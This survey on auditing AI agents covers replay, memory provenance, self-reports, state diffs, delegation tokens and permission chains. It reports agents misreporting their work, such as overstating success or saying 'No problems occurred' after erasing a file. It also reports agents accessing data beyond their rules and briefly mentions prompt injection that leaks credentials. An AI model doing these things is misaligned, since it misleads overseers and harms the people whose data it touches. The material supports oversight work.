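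A Git commit identifies the exact contents of every file it includes. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends linking each accepted software change to the state of the repository, the version of the requirements, the task configuration, the tool interactions and the results of the checks. This works well for an agent that edits code. But a commit leaves out uncommitted edits, packages installed elsewhere on the machine and all running processes, so it would be a poor record of the prior state if the agent had been repairing a live server.

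### What replay can and cannot show

An auditor who has the prior state may want to run the agent's step again. ActiveGraph can do this without calling the model. It stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the system message, the model's name and the tool definitions. During a replay, an identical request receives the stored response. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. Nakajima's demonstration, with 103 model calls, produced an identical log of 671 events each time.

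This kind of replay can show that the recorded responses account for what the harness did. For version 19, it could show that the new account number was in the model's response and didn't come from a fault in the harness. It can't show why the model responded that way, because the model doesn't run during the replay.

If the auditor does call the model again, the answer may be different. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness in theory, but hosted models still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter:

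$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change the calculation and occasionally lead the model to choose a different word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from thousands of queries to OpenAI's service diverged even with fixed random seeds, though only at a small number of positions. One changed word may be enough to change the rest of an answer, because the model bases each word on those before it.

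A company that runs its own model can avoid much of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, which is software for serving models. The mode keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. Shah also found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have this control. Once the provider withdraws the model, the customer can't run it at all, and testing its successor would show only what the successor does. A replay could still use stored responses from the withdrawn model.

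If the model is still available, an auditor can run it many times and see how the results vary. Shah's software reruns the agent from a chosen step and reports how often each outcome follows. For the supplier row, the auditor could restore the context from before the write and run the agent 50 times with the email and 50 times without it. If the new account number appeared in 45 of the runs with the email and in none of the others, that would be strong evidence that the email influenced the agent. If it appeared in only one run with the email, the auditor would know that the agent could have taken the number from the email, but not that it did so in the original run.

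When an agent decides an early step again in these experiments, it also decides every later step again, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. This rule found the right step in a small artificial example with a known answer, but Shah hasn't tested it with real tools that have side effects.

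Auditors should also use simulated tools when they restore an agent from a checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* cites work showing that a restored agent may word its requests slightly differently. An outside service can then treat a repeated request as new and, for example, make a payment twice.

Replay also depends on details that are easy to lose. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the logs recorded which tools the agents used but did not consistently record the arguments and results. When a decision changed between runs, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs. An auditor would probably most want to examine these cases, but nobody could check from the logs whether the evidence supported the decisions.

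*AI Agent Observability in Finance* suggests a realistic test of whether the records are good enough. The auditor replays a sample of decisions, reports how often the results match, and explains any mismatch using only the records, not the agent's own account. This seems better than requiring identical text, because a differently worded closing message wouldn't change what the agent read, overwrote or sent to the database.

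### Memory that lasts between tasks

Stored memory is harder to audit than the rest of the agent's state because it may have built up over months. Suppose the purchasing agent had saved a note three weeks earlier that the supplier had a new bank account, and the harness loaded this note before the write. A complete record of reads would show that the account number came from memory, but not how it got there.

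The user may not know about the note either. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them on its own initiative.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends that each entry include its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, and a history of updates. It also recommends that memory systems separate raw observations from facts the agent extracted or inferred. With this information, an auditor could tell whether the note was a copy of the supplier's email or the agent's guess.

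Few systems seem to offer this much. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and related topics. Of these, 153 dealt with provenance, mostly through static logs that don't track how one entry led to another. Only 27 had any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The figure of 27 is approximate, because in a check on part of the collection, two people agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as having rollback. The collection is also incomplete, but errors of this size can't explain the gap between 27 and 269.

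The 27 works also differ in what they can undo. Some can restore an earlier version of a stored fact, some can reverse the completed steps of an unfinished task, and some can undo an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest ability according to the survey. Restoring stored facts is the easiest of the three and matters most for establishing the prior state.

Memory systems save space by condensing many entries into one summary. According to the survey, an accurate summary can still lose the links to its sources. If the agent had condensed a month of supplier emails into a single note, even a perfect snapshot of its memory would not show which email contained the account number.

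Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to keep these links in *MemLineage* by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one and giving each influence a weight. An auditor could follow the links from the note back to the email. However, the system has to estimate the influences, and its guarantee about tracing untrusted content holds only if every link in the chain has a weight above a set threshold.

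Other systems save earlier versions of the memory itself. Google's Vertex AI can record revisions of individual entries, while *ChronoMem* (2026) saves versions of the whole memory and can restore any of them. Saving the whole memory is more useful to an auditor, because the entries that an agent retrieves can depend on what else is stored. If the auditor restored only the note about the bank account, the agent might retrieve an entry that did not exist when it wrote version 19.

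## How can the changes an AI made be established?

An auditor may have three sources of evidence about a change: the agent's description of it, the harness's log of the tool calls it carried out, and the difference in the data before and after. In the supplier case, the agent's closing message might be "I've updated the supplier's address". The log might show a database call with a new address and a new account number, and the database would hold version 19. The message would be true, but it would omit the new account number, which is the change the auditor most needs to know about.

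### What the agent said it did

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message, or self-report. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, containing 355,942 tool calls. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its self-report.

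A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple rules matched a claim to a logged action if it named the same file or command, and a model judged the claims that the rules couldn't place, which were slightly more than half. If $L$ is the log and $R$ is the report, omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{some claim } c \in R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}$$

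Across 5,115 sessions, reports omitted 90.6% of the agent's actions on average. In a second test, a model tried to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands, from the report alone. Its lists scored 0.202 on average against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

The one-in-eleven figure depends partly on the counting method, which matches each claim to at most one action. "I edited all twelve test files" would therefore count as one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length could match only 4 of the 59, or about 7%. The authors accept that any report will be shorter than its log. Their result is good evidence that a report can't replace a log, but it doesn't show that agents conceal their work.

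A report that leaves things out is only a weak sign that the work will need correcting. According to the paper's abstract, omission didn't depend on whether a developer later had to correct the work. The detailed results show a difference, but of only about 1.6 percentage points.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the stated plan, $P$. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types and calculated

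$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order. A positive result means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.548. Where they departed furthest, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than what the agent had done.

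The formula itself produces some of this rise. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be positive. When the agent departs far from the plan, the formula allows positive values but doesn't force them, so the drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

One part of the study failed validation. The model that matched claims to actions also labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, and it labelled 35.3% of them unsupported. To check these labels, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 claims by hand. They found 36% of these claims supported, while the model had labelled 67% as supported. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%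 figure. They also don't claim that reports are wrong about outcomes or that agents intend to mislead anyone.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of unsupported claims, using the same collection of sessions. One author compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

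They also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the task's success, though the agents had often done some real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". An auditor who searched the log for a successful health check would have found a genuine one, but it applied to the previous version. The new version hadn't started.

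Automated checking of reports can work better than the failed validation suggests. Yang and colleagues built a detector using GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Both methods needed a log because they compared the report with the session's records.

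An agent's admission of failure seems to be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. The numbers are small, but an auditor could reasonably give an admission more weight than a claim of success.

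### Can an auditor rely on the model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but that reasoning may not show an auditor why the agent changed the account number. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. So even if the purchasing agent's reasoning never mentions the email, the account number may still have come from it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work showing that reasoning can look faithful and still omit key factors, and that this varies sharply between families of models.

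*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model might need written reasoning to reconcile three conflicting invoices, but would not need it to copy an account number from an email. The paper also cites a 2026 result that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

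The company may not have the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had kept summaries. An auditor should use whatever reasoning survives as a lead. If it mentions a new account number in an email, the auditor can check the email.

### What the tool calls leave out

The log of tool calls is better evidence than either kind of text, assuming the harness recorded the calls correctly. But the wording of a call may not show all its effects. For example, a database call that updates every row where the supplier has a given name will change two rows if two suppliers share that name.

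Shell commands, which agents use to run programs on a computer, can be even harder to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. An ordinary command to build a program can run a hidden script that changes settings elsewhere on the machine. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People publish the cases that alarm them, so these reports can't show how often agents cause damage.

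### Comparing the states before and after

An auditor can compare snapshots from before and after the action instead of interpreting commands. For a database row, this means comparing each column, and for a folder, listing the added, deleted and edited files. The comparison usually includes irrelevant differences, such as a "last updated" time that changes with every write.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, had to remove such differences when they built training data for agents. In one part of their method, an agent explores a system and produces some result, and a model writes a user request that would lead to that result. The researchers then restore the system to its starting state, and an agent carries out the request. If the task involves changing data, they accept the second run only when

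$$\phi(s'_H) = \phi(s_H)$$

Here $s_H$ and $s'_H$ are the final states of the exploratory run and the second run, and $\phi$ removes timestamps, temporary identifiers and other details that don't affect the meaning of the task. For tasks that only retrieve information, the answer is checked against what the exploratory run found. This process accepted 13,824 runs. Training on the full dataset, followed by a second stage of training, raised a model's score on one benchmark from 16.9 to 56.2. The gain shows that the data is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the comparison of states is correct.

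An auditor has to be careful about what to remove before comparing states. The time of a write may show whether an approval came before it, so the company should keep the original timestamps and ignore them only during the comparison. Version numbers can matter even when the values are identical. *Global Coherence* (2026) tested a simple pipeline in which someone reissued a source as a new revision with the same value. Checks that looked only at current values accepted outdated work in all eight cases, while a check that reread the revision numbers just before saving accepted none. The test was artificial, so it shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

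A comparison of two snapshots also misses anything that changed and then changed back between them. If the purchasing agent had entered a new account number, waited for a payment to go out and restored the old number, the row would look the same in both snapshots, and the auditor would need a record of each write to detect the change.

### Recording the effects of each command

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that records what each of an agent's commands does to the files on a computer. It works as follows:

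1. When a command creates or edits a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately, as DeltaBox does.
2. YoloFS adds entries to a journal when a path gets new contents or when the command deletes or renames a file. Each entry also identifies what was at that path before.
3. After the command finishes, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal. The entries between two markers belong to one command.
4. YoloFS uses those entries to list the files that the command created, modified, deleted or renamed, and shows the list to the agent.
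5. The agent can return to an earlier marker if something looks wrong. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three.

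These were tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines, where a missing file is easy to notice. The deployment example also shows that a complete list of effects isn't enough to judge whether they were acceptable. The recording had little effect on speed in tests on a large file, where reading and writing stayed within about 2% of the speeds of an ordinary Linux filesystem.

YoloFS would need some changes for use in audits. If the agent reverses a command, the journal keeps the evidence of what it reversed, but if the user discards the whole session, YoloFS clears the journal. The company would have to copy the journal before that happens. The journal also groups changes by the markers around them, so if a program keeps running in the background, the journal would presumably list its later changes under the wrong command.

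### When someone else changes the same data

Suppose the purchasing agent's tool wrote only the address and account number, so the clerk's corrected phone number survived in version 19. An auditor who knows that the agent read version 17 might compare versions 17 and 19 to see what the agent changed, and so wrongly attribute the phone correction to the agent.

| Comparison | Writer | Differences |
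|---|---|---|
| Version 17 with version 19 | Appears to be the agent alone | Phone number, address, account number |
| Version 17 with version 18 | Clerk | Phone number |
| Version 18 with version 19 | Purchasing agent | Address, account number |

The database can prevent this mistake by recording, for every write, who made it, when, which version it replaced, and the old and new values. The clerk and the agent need separate database accounts, or the entries won't distinguish them. Each entry should also include the version the writer had read, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends.

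Snapshots of a shared folder have the same weakness as the comparison of versions 17 and 19, because they combine everyone's changes. YoloFS avoids this by keeping each agent session's changes separate until the user applies them.

Concurrent changes are also a problem when all the writers are agents. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that removes an outdated feature from a large program. Two agents edit the same test file, and one silently overwrites the other's work. The remaining tests can still pass, because the tests that would have failed are gone or now run with the wrong set-up. Each agent's log would show a successful edit.

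Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's footprint, meaning everything the task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. An auditor could use footprints to find edits that may have overwritten each other. The system has to record the footprints as the agents work, because nobody can predict everything an agent will read.

In their tests on the program above, running tasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but it caused overwrites and reads of outdated data. A revised plan that ran the conflicting tasks in order succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything sequentially. This was one task with a plan written by hand, so the speed-up may not carry over to other work.

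### Reads that leave no trace in the data

Reading a record can disclose confidential data without changing anything. If the purchasing agent opened another supplier's row and quoted its bank details in an email, the supplier database would be identical before and after. The company would need a log of which records the agent opened, what it received and where it sent the information.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to detect this kind of behaviour as well as unwanted changes. It takes snapshots before and after each run, and logs tool calls, data access, state changes and messages between agents. After the run, a program checks the evidence against rules that the agents couldn't see. It also searches messages for sensitive details, such as patient data or payment credentials, that an agent sent to someone who wasn't entitled to them. This search would probably miss information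 that an agent had paraphrased.

This evidence is independent of the agent's own report but depends partly on the harness, because HarnessAudit reads the tool calls of Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw from session files those harnesses write.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. Most of the tasks involved teams of agents with different roles. These are some of the results, on scales from 0 to 1:

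| Set-up | Task completion | Compliance in using ordinary tools | Compliance in accessing data | Compliance in sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Access to data had the lowest compliance score in all ten set-ups. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed more of the work than any other combination, so an auditor who examined only the finished work would have ranked it first, but it had one of the lower compliance scores. Overall scores, which combine completion, compliance and stability, ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 in the results table, although the best score in the paper's text is 0.32.

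The compliance scoring is harsh. Each serious violation deducts 0.30 from a category's score and each minor one deducts 0.15, so four serious violations reduce it to zero. Calling a tool that the task didn't require counts as a minor violation. A score of 0.14 therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the accesses were improper. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. But the case for logging reads doesn't depend on the exact scores, because a snapshot can't show a read.

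YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, and it records the requests it blocks or refers to the user. It doesn't record reads that existing rules allow, so an auditor couldn't use its journal as a complete list of what the agent saw.

### Emails and payments

When an agent sends an email or makes a payment, part of the effect lies outside the company's systems. For an email, the company can save the exact message, the recipient, the time and the email service's reply, including any message number, but it can't take a snapshot of the recipient's inbox. For a payment, it can save the instruction as evidence of what the agent asked for, and later check the bank's own record to see whether the money moved.

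Restoring an old state usually can't undo these effects, so the company has to take a compensating action, as Mraz and colleagues point out. If the supplier payment goes to the wrong account, the company might obtain a refund, which would restore its balance. The log should contain both the payment and the refund, because comparing the balances before and after would show neither.

A lost connection creates another difficulty. If the agent sends a payment instruction and receives no reply, the log won't show whether the bank acted on it. The agent may then try again and pay twice. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) mentions two established techniques that help:

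- **A transactional outbox** saves the outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change that prompted it. Another program then sends the message. If the purchasing company notified suppliers in this way, an auditor could link the email about new bank details directly to version 19.
- **An idempotent receiver** recognises a message that it has already processed and ignores the repeat. If the agent uses the same payment number for both attempts, the bank makes one payment, and an auditor can see that the second request was a retry.

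According to the paper, these techniques don't guarantee that an outside effect happens exactly once. An outbox entry shows only that the company's system queued something to send, so the auditor still needs evidence of delivery.

### Marking AI-written code

Companies that use coding agents may want to know later which lines an agent wrote. Git stores an author and a message with every commit. The simplest method is to add a line to the message naming the agent as a co-author. This labels the whole commit, so if a developer wrote half of it, the label doesn't show which half.

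A more precise method is to commit the agent's edits separately under its own name. Git's "blame" command shows the last commit that changed each line, so a reader can pick out the agent's lines. But if a developer reformats the file, Git attributes the reformatted lines to the developer, and if the team combines several commits into one before merging, Git attributes all their lines to the combined commit. The harness could instead save a list of the lines the agent wrote, with a hash of their contents, and attach the list to the commit, but it would have to update the list as people edited the file.

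Git also doesn't record everything a coding agent may change. Zhong and colleagues note that it leaves out everything outside the project, as well as files the user has told it to ignore. In their study of misuse, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known scope involved harm outside the project. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can overwrite or delete.

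A label that says "human" or "AI" may not be very informative even when it is correct. *Who Asked for This?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, argues that such a label can't explain how rounds of proofreading and rewriting shaped a passage. When the changes are drastic, comparing versions may not show which words came from which earlier ones. The paper argues for linking each request to the passages it affected and the resulting changes. The same approach would suit code, where an auditor may care less about who typed a line than whether anyone asked for it.

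## How does a record show which agent acted, and for whom?

Many agents work with their users' credentials. Suppose the employee has signed in to the supplier database and lets the purchasing agent use that session. The database then logs the employee as the writer of version 19. An auditor reading this entry would think the employee had typed in the new bank account number.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, reports that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own. South wrote the paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in to websites and apps. The paper recommends replacing such impersonation with delegation, in which the agent proves it has the user's permission but remains identifiable as a separate party.

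Giving agents their own credential doesn't help much if they all share it. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, describes how this happens on platforms that host many agents for each customer. The person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it will use, so the customer ends up with one credential for all its agents. The database log would then show that an agent wrote version 19, but not which one. (Carleton's proposal is an early draft and doesn't represent the position of Anthropic, Carleton's employer.)

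### How delegated access works

Companies can avoid both problems with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use another service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply it to agents in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. For the supplier database, it would work like this:

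1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the company's authorisation server. The employee signs in there and approves the access that the agent has asked for.
2. The authorisation server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the authorisation server and exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent sends the token to the database along with its request.
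5. The database checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request. It then makes the change and logs both the employee and the agent.

The token is a small signed file. A constructed one for this case might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.buyer.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/agent/purchasing-07" },
  "aud": "https://suppliers.buyer.example",
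  "scope": "supplier.read supplier.write",
  "exp": 1785229500,
  "jti": "token-9f31"
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the employee, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the permissions, the expiry time and the token's identifier. Because the authorisation server signs the token, the database can detect any alteration.

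Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. This is sensible, since a thief might find a usable token in a log. But an auditor can't recover the identities of the agent and whoever it acted for from a hash, so the database should also save them in separate fields.

The field names vary between proposals. South puts the agent in "act" or "azp", while Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id". When an agent acts on its own behalf, as in Carleton's design, the agent is the subject ("sub"). An auditor who assumes that "sub" is always a person could mistake an agent for its user, so the company should document which convention it follows.

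This token would be good evidence that the employee had delegated supplier edits to the purchasing agent. It wouldn't show that the employee wanted a new account number, because "supplier.write" covers the whole row. If the company had a separate permission for addresses, the database could have refused the change to the account number. Evidence that someone approved this particular change would have to come from another record.

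Even if the log identifies the right agent, it could also be wrong about who made the request, because anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues describe preventing this by having the agent sign a proof with a private key for each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. They also require the harness to keep credentials away from the language model, since hidden instructions in an email might cause the model to reveal them.

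Some agents don't use tokens. An agent that controls a browser clicks the same buttons as the user, often in a session the user has already opened, and South says that services can hardly tell the agent from the user. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have agents sign their web requests. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so the website would still need other evidence of the person the agent was working for.

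Suppose three employees with different permissions share the purchasing agent and instruct it in one chat channel. South found no popular protocol that handles this case. The company could record the channel, as Carleton's design allows, but an auditor would then have to search the messages to find out who asked for the change.

### A delegation signed by the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a fuller record of the delegation several months before the OpenID Foundation paper. The user signs in, registers the agent with the service that handles sign-ins, and then issues a delegation token. The agent ends up with three tokens:

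- **The user's ID token** contains information about the person and is the same kind that websites already use.
- **The agent ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, limitations and links to other systems.
- **The delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, and includes limits such as an expiry time.

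The user signs the delegation token, whereas the authorisation server signs an ordinary access token. This gives an auditor more direct evidence of the user's consent, but the user would need a signing key and a safe way to use it. The token can also include a summary of the agent's goal. In the supplier case, this might be "change the supplier's address", and an auditor could see at once that version 19 went beyond that goal.

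A database can't reliably enforce an instruction written in ordinary language, such as "Edit the address and nothing else." South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal permissions, which the user then checks. The instruction above could become a rule that allows writes only to the address columns. They left for future work the question of how reliably models can do this. If the company keeps both the original sentence and the formal rule, an auditor can at least see whether a mistake arose in the translation.

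### What should an agent identifier refer to?

"The purchasing agent" could mean several things, and each helps an auditor in a different way.

| The identifier refers to | What an auditor can find | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Known faults of that model | Which of the many agents using it acted |
| The configuration | The agent's instructions, tools and settings | Which run made the change |
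| The running instance | The log and context of that run | Its model and instructions, unless the company saved them |
| The operator | The organisation that answers for the agent | Which of its agents acted |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, with separate fields for identifying an agent. Its tokens must identify the type of agent, the model, the provider and the running instance, and should include the model's version. There is no field for the agent's standing instructions, so two agents with very different instructions could look alike apart from their instance numbers. The provider may be the vendor that hosts the agent, in which case the purchasing company needs to be recorded elsewhere.

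In the IETF draft, an agent is a kind of workload, meaning a running piece of software. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, unique within the organisation's systems and unchanged for as long as that workload identity lasts. It can be a SPIFFE ID, an existing format that looks like a web address and appears in the "act" field of the token above. The agent also needs a cryptographic key to prove that the identifier belongs to it. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, partly because they convey no identity.

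A workload may cover more than one run. If the purchasing agent is one program that handles 300 requests a day, all 300 would have the same identifier. The log should therefore also include a task identifier, for which OIDC-A has a recommended field.

Carleton would make the identifier a meaningless string that the platform never changes or reassigns. The agent's name is a separate label that people can edit, and nobody should use it to attribute actions. If the company retires its "Purchasing Agent" in June and gives the name to a new one in July, an auditor whose log contains only names could blame the new agent for what the old one did. The string is unique only among agents from the same issuer, so the log should record the issuer too.

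For audits, it seems best to give each agent a permanent identifier and record the other details beside it, so that the company can upgrade the model without losing track of the agent. The company must also be able to look up old identifiers. Otherwise, an auditor who found "purchasing-07" in a log a year after the agent was retired might have no way of learning what it was. South recommends permanently removing a retired agent's identity from every connected system, so that an attacker can't revive it. The company can remove the agent's permissions and still keep an archived description of it.

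An identifier is also of little use if nobody checked who registered it. South points out that some tool servers have let any program register itself and receive a client ID, with no link to a real developer or company. An auditor could then find a different ID for every agent in the log and still be unable to trace any of them to someone responsible.

### Following a chain of agents

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent gives the database work to a records agent, which calls the database tool. The tool should be able to trace the records agent's authority back to the employee. In OIDC-A, the token can contain a list of delegation steps:

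| Step | Who delegated | Who received | Time | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Purchasing agent | 10:02 | Read email; read and write supplier rows |
| 2 | Purchasing agent | Records agent | 10:04 | Read and write supplier rows |

Each step also identifies the server that issued or validated it. Before it accepts the request, the tool has to apply seven rules:

1. The steps must be in order of time.
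2. The tool must trust the issuer of every step.
3. The party that received authority in one step must be the one that delegates it in the next.
4. Each step's permissions must be a subset of those the delegator held.
5. The tool must enforce any further limits in the chain, such as a maximum duration.
6. If the steps have their own signatures, the tool must check them.
7. The chain must satisfy the tool's own policies, such as a maximum length.

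The third rule would reveal if someone had removed the purchasing agent from a longer chain. The fourth would stop the records agent from claiming a permission the purchasing agent never had, such as permission to read email.

The protection is weaker than the list suggests. The fourth rule allows an agent to pass on all its permissions, because a set is a subset of itself. Signatures on individual steps are optional, and without them the tool depends on whoever signed the finished token. The chain itself is also optional. The specification requires only the most recent delegator, so a token for the records agent could identify the purchasing agent and leave out the employee. A company that wants to use these tokens for audits should require the full chain.

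The chain can also break after it reaches the tool, which may need its own access to the database. Kasselman and colleagues say the tool shouldn't forward the token it received, because this increases the risk of theft. It can exchange the token for a new one that the database will accept. South notes that many tool servers use custom arrangements for this step, and that a gateway may swap a detailed token for a simple API key if an older system needs one. The database log would then show only the key. The auditor would also need the gateway's log, and a shared request number or similar identifier to match the entries.

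### Does recording the chain limit it?

A complete chain might show that the employee gave the purchasing agent far too much authority and that the agent passed all of it on. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes this objection to existing methods of delegation. The OAuth token exchange standard can record several parties by nesting "act" claims, but it doesn't calculate how much authority each should lose or take account of what an agent has already done. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email could combine the two permissions to leak the files, and every log entry would look properly authorised.

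Muruaga's solution is to have software outside the agents calculate the permissions at each step. A scope consists of permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$ and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. For party $i$ in the chain, the software combines the previous party's scope with the limits of party $i$'s own role. For resources and forbidden combinations, this gives

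$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_i = X_{i-1} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

and $A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$.

An agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the previous party's scope allow, and it inherits every forbidden combination. For example, if the records agent's role covers supplier rows and stock levels, it can edit only the supplier rows when acting for a purchasing agent that has no access to stock levels. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one step to the next, as long as the software also keeps a running total of the risk budget used. However, the set may stay the same if the roles are too broad.

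Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, build the limits into the tokens. Their system issues a capability token, which permits one type of action on one resource for a short time and a fixed number of calls. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent can give another agent a child token, but only if

$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d$$

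Here $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the number of calls, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further delegations allowed. Primes mark the child token's values. When an agent presents a child token, a gateway checks every signature and limit back to the original token, and that nobody has revoked any token in the chain. The chain is therefore evidence of who delegated the authority, and the gateway also uses it to restrict that authority.

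This answers Muruaga's objection well, but only if the first token is narrow. The action and resource stay the same at every step, so if the purchasing agent starts with permission to write the whole supplier row, the records agent can receive that permission too.

In a separate check, AgentCap refuses a call if a value the company has marked as sensitive came only from an untrusted source. If the company had marked bank account numbers, the agent couldn't have used one that appeared only in an email. The check would also have blocked a change requested in a genuine supplier's notice until the number appeared in a source the company trusted. Each token also contains the identifier of the log entry that records the decision to issue it, so an auditor can trace a write to the reasons for allowing it.

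Where an agent gets a narrower token affects what an auditor can find later. If the agent has to request it from the authorisation server, the server can log every delegation. South describes other formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent make a narrower token by itself. This is faster, but the server may have no record of the delegation, so the only evidence may be in the token. A token made this way is also harder to cancel. If the employee withdrew permission at 10:05, the records agent might still have a working token at 10:06. The auditor would need to know when the employee withdrew permission and when the tool was notified.

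### What the tests measured

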